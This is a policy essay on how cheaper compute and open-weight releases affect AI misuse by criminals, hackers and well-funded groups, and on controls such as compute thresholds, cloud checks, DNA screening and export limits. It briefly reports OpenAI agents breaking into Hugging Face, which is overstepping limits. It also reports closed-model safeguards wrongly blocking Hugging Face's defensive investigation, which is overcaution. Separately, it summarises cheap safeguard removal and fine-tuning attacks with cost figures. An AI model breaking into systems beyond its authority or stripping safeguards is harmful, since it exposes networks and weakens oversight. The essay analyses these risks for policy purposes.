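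A well-funded non-state group could attempt frontier training and would lose only time if its runs failed. Without engineers who had done this before, it would probably produce a worse model than Kimi K3, which it could have downloaded at the start.

Small companies would gain the most. A start-up with twelve good engineers could run as many experiments as a large laboratory, and some start-ups would probably get close to the frontier. The thought experiment assumes that none of them publishes the result, which is hard to believe once hundreds of companies can train such models.

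### Frozen prices and new weights

The past year came close to this case. The price of renting an H100 rose, yet open models went from scoring zero on OpenAI's simulated networks to sometimes finishing AISI and CAISI's 32-step attack. Users benefited from that improvement without cheaper chips, but developers needed a lot of chips to produce it, so the year is evidence about the price of compute, not its quantity.

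If compute prices froze but new models kept coming out, the lone individual and the criminal group would still get a more capable model every few months at roughly today's cost per token. The well-funded group would get better advice for whatever scientists it had. The small company could build on each new release but still couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so the freeze would hold it back more than it would any of the malicious actors.

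If compute prices stayed where they are, cost would still limit who can run a private copy of the largest models, because those models keep growing. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 63 H100s, and running the model would take more.

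We can roughly compare the two experiments using the earlier figures for simulated network attacks. Suppose each run costs $50 and a failed run has a 20% chance of ending the attack on that network. Kimi K3 succeeds in 10% of runs, and a better published model, about as good as today's best closed ones, succeeds in 65%. The table gives the average number of successful attacks.

| Attacker's money and access | Kimi K3 at today's price | Kimi K3 with free compute | Better model at today's price |
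|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and a way into 3 networks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| $1,000 and a way into 50 networks | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| $10,000 and a way into 50 networks | 18 | 18 | 45 |

Free compute helps only the attacker in the middle row, who can get into many networks but has little money. It helps that attacker more than the better model does, and a tenfold fall in price would help just as much as free compute. Such attackers may be uncommon, since someone who can get into 50 networks can probably find $10,000. But there would be more such attackers if stolen passwords became very cheap.

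### A tenfold price fall, actor by actor

A tenfold fall in compute costs is a more realistic test than free compute. The table assumes that hosts pass the full saving on to customers and that everything else stays as it is in late 2026.

| Actor | Likely route | What runs out first | Effect of a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual planning one attack | Hosted model, or an altered one at home | Practical skill and materials | Saves about $27 |
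| Lone hacker | Hosted model or stolen access | Usually ways into networks, sometimes tokens | Up to ten times as many attempts |
| Criminal group | Hosted or altered model | Bank accounts, contact details, ways into networks | More victims until those run out, and a private Kimi K3 for $6,400 a month instead of $64,000 |
| Well-funded non-state group | Private copy of a large model | Specialists it can trust | Little while people do the skilled work, more if agents can do it |
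| Small company | Training or adapting its own model | Compute | A final run like DeepSeek-V3's for $560,000 instead of $5.6 million |

Cheaper chips would weaken the controls that depend on hosts, even where they don't let criminals do anything new. At $64,000 a month, most gangs would rather use a hosted service and risk losing the account. At $6,400, many could afford to leave the service, and no company would then be able to notice what they were doing.

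The entry for the well-funded group is the least certain, because it depends on how much skilled work AI agents can take over.

### Cheaper compute for the companies that publish

Cheaper compute could also help malicious actors who don't buy it themselves, because more companies could afford to train capable models and publish them.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in about a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At a tenth of the price, the same work would cost $14 million and $22 million, which many start-ups and governments could afford. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are already building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from someone else's open-weight model, and four do both. Cheaper compute would let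 more of them train from scratch, and some would presumably publish their models.

An offender needs only the best published model, so danger would not rise in proportion to the number of publishers. Suppose each developer able to train a model with some dangerous skill has an independent 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 67% with five such developers and 99% with 20. Extra developers therefore matter most when publication is rare. At present several companies compete to publish the best open model, so another publisher adds little danger unless its model is better.

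Cheaper compute would also make each capability available sooner. If every developer got ten times as much compute for its money, and the compute needed for a given result fell sixfold a year, published models would reach each level of capability about 15 months earlier. That is an upper limit, because developers also need data and engineers. But every offender would benefit, including those who spend nothing on compute.

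The indirect effect is therefore probably larger for harms that depend on a model's capability, such as helping with a difficult laboratory project or breaking into a well-defended network, while the direct effect is probably larger for fraud, where last year's model is good enough and the offender wants more messages. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so this judgement is based on reasoning and the few cases described above.

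### Who publishes weights, and why

The size of the indirect effect depends on why companies publish their models, and the price of chips doesn't seem to be the main reason. Chinese developers supply nearly all current open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that these companies gave up revenue by publishing but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) adds that government support has played a substantial part, and that neither this support nor the companies' business models are certain to last.

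In 2026 Alibaba kept its most capable model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons. Cheaper compute could push such decisions either way, because it makes a model less expensive to give away but also makes it easier for a company to run the model itself and charge customers for access.

Governments may have more influence than chip prices over who gets dangerous AI. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a company would need a licence to export a model that has at least two trillion weights, took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of models with strong hacking skills unless they were already public. The Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use such models against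 critical infrastructure.

The draft is lenient towards open models. The Straits Times reports that it exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Colville thinks the new system could become either a formality or a real means of control. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the ministries set a 15 November deadline for comments, but companies had to start registering exports at once. Moonshot AI still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 2.8 trillion weights, in early November.

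If Beijing did refuse licences for the best models, the world would move closer to the scenario with no new weights. The supply would shrink but not end, because OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish models. Offenders would keep everything already online, but their models would slowly fall behind the defenders', whatever happened to chip prices.

### What training-compute thresholds catch

Laws that regulate AI by compute impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. The case for them rests on Pilz and colleagues' argument that the biggest spenders usually reach dangerous capabilities first, so governments can make those companies test for such capabilities and share what they find. That case doesn't depend on compute being what holds back small malicious actors, because the laws apply to the few large, easily found companies whose models those actors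 might later download.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the European Union's compute thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can contest this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, training with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations is one sign that a model is general-purpose.

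A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $17 million at the cost per operation of DeepSeek-V3's final run. V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the threshold, although it was not far behind the best models of its day. Better algorithms will let more capable models stay below the threshold. Cheaper chips would bring small companies under the law, since a run at the threshold would cost $1.7 million if prices fell tenfold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) therefore recommends using compute only as a rough first filter and deciding the hard cases with tests of dangerous capabilities. The Chinese draft addresses the same weakness by adding a leaderboard rank.

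Thresholds are much worse at catching people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or roughly 930,000 chip-hours. The modifications described earlier give a sense of scale, though they involved other models.

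| Modification | Chip-hours | Share of the one-third line for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volkov's removal of Llama 3's refusals | 0.75 | under 0.0001% |
| Zhou and colleagues' training campaign with four agents | 3,086 | 0.3% |
| A 10,000-step attack on a filtered model, scaled up to a trillion weights | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| An attack with $1 million of compute | 500,000 | 54% |

An attacker could make a model more dangerous in any of these ways without becoming its provider. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most harmful changes need almost no compute. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much. A threshold low enough to include Volkov's 45 minutes on one chip would also cover nearly every hobbyist who adapts a model, and people with criminal plans still wouldn't comply. The rule is, however, a reasonable way to divide responsibilities between companies.

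Compute thresholds also miss specialised biological models, some of which cost a few thousand dollars to train.

### Checks on cloud customers

Governments could require cloud companies to verify who rents their chips and to report suspicious jobs, as banks do with large payments. It is hard to decide how large a job should trigger these checks. A threshold of 1,000 chip-hours, which cost about $2,700 at October's rental prices, would cover a training campaign like Zhou and colleagues' and anyone who ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for longer than 31 hours. It would also cover many ordinary businesses. It would miss safeguard removal, which takes minutes and no longer needs a rented chip.

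Most offenders who need a large model buy tokens instead of chips, so the checks would also have to cover companies that host models. But an offender who uses a stolen key appears to be the key's owner, and the Russian-speaking criminal used bots and paid services to get past identity checks elsewhere. Customer checks are therefore most useful against a rarer actor, the well-funded group that needs a big cluster for weeks to train or run a large model in private. Such a group has few other places to get that much compute. Cheaper chips would weaken this control by making it easier to own the hardware.

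Gomes would build the control into chips, which would keep a verifiable record of large training runs and limit any workload without such a record. This control could in theory apply wherever someone ran a model. But Gomes acknowledges that millions of existing chips lack this feature. A small model on a home computer would need only one of them.

### Controls closer to the harm

Developers can filter a model's training data before anyone can download the model. Filtering can force a malicious actor to look elsewhere for specialist knowledge, which is often harder to find than compute. It is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. Tse and colleagues consider it among the most durable defences for open models, but recommend combining it with others.

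DNA-synthesis screening restricts access to materials. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. Tse and colleagues list mandatory sequence checks among the measures that would make a society more resilient to misuse. In the earlier example of a six-step project, a novice with AI help on five steps had a 0.34% chance of success, because the last step, obtaining a controlled material, succeeded only 2% of the time. If screening halved that step's success rate to 1%, the total would fall to 0.17%, however cheap compute became. Screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, since an offender has to find just one that doesn't.

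Better cyber defence leaves fewer ways into networks and makes failed attacks easier to notice. It works against every attacker, whether they use a closed model, a published one or none. It also benefits more from cheaper compute than any other control, because a company can let a model attack its own systems thousands of times without the risk of being noticed and shut out. Closed models also give defenders a few months' lead over anyone using published ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that lead to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Organisations still have to install the fixes, and the small ones that Kimi K3 could threaten are often the slowest to do so.

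### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Kimi K3 made release policy a public dispute. Its performance and low price alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter against restrictions (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, and the letter later had more than 200 signatories.

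Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a released model and altered copies are hard to trace. But it opposes a prohibition because attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. It adds that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, which would tend to increase the number of companies able to publish models.

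One incident that month supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

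Amodei's main disagreement with the letter was over whether open models help defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that they help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. The letter is more convincing about software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, but it has no answer to the biological case. If Amodei is right that widely available materials could be enough, DNA screening would also protect less than its supporters hope.

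Amodei's case for chip controls depends on the indirect effect: he said they would reduce misuse by slowing the training of models beyond the reach of American law. That is plausible, because the controls raise costs for the companies that publish models, though not for the people who download them. But smugglers evade the controls. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

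Both sides have money at stake. Most signatories have a business interest in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes, and some sell chips or host other companies' models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an administration adviser, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

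Toh and Jain want to go further than tests. They would let anyone download models built for learning, require registration for more capable ones and forbid public release of frontier weights. They argue that a regulator who tests the original model learns little about the altered copies that follow. Gomes objects that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels, and that customers can also strip a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. In one experiment, this cost less than $0.20. Toh and Jain answer that the service's provider can notice and close the account. Their answer seems right, and much of Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere concerns smuggled chips and employees using forbidden chatbots, which isn't quite the same as withholding weights.

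A stronger objection to release limits is that they work only if nearly every capable developer complies. Such compliance is conceivable while only a handful of companies can train these models, but it becomes harder to achieve as compute gets cheaper. For the same reason, Amodei said that testing would have to be global and include China.

Developers have options between full release and none. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it opened the model to customers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models test how dangerous an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it, and that they set a lower threshold for dangerous capability than they would for a closed model. They think lighter checks are enough for models well below the frontier. This avoids burdening every small developer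 and concentrates effort on the few releases that would give offenders something new.

The United States has so far done the opposite. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials told AI companies in August that the government's voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The programme would thus leave out models that nobody can withdraw if a test later goes badly. Testing them is possible, since AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. But neither institute had the power to delay the release.
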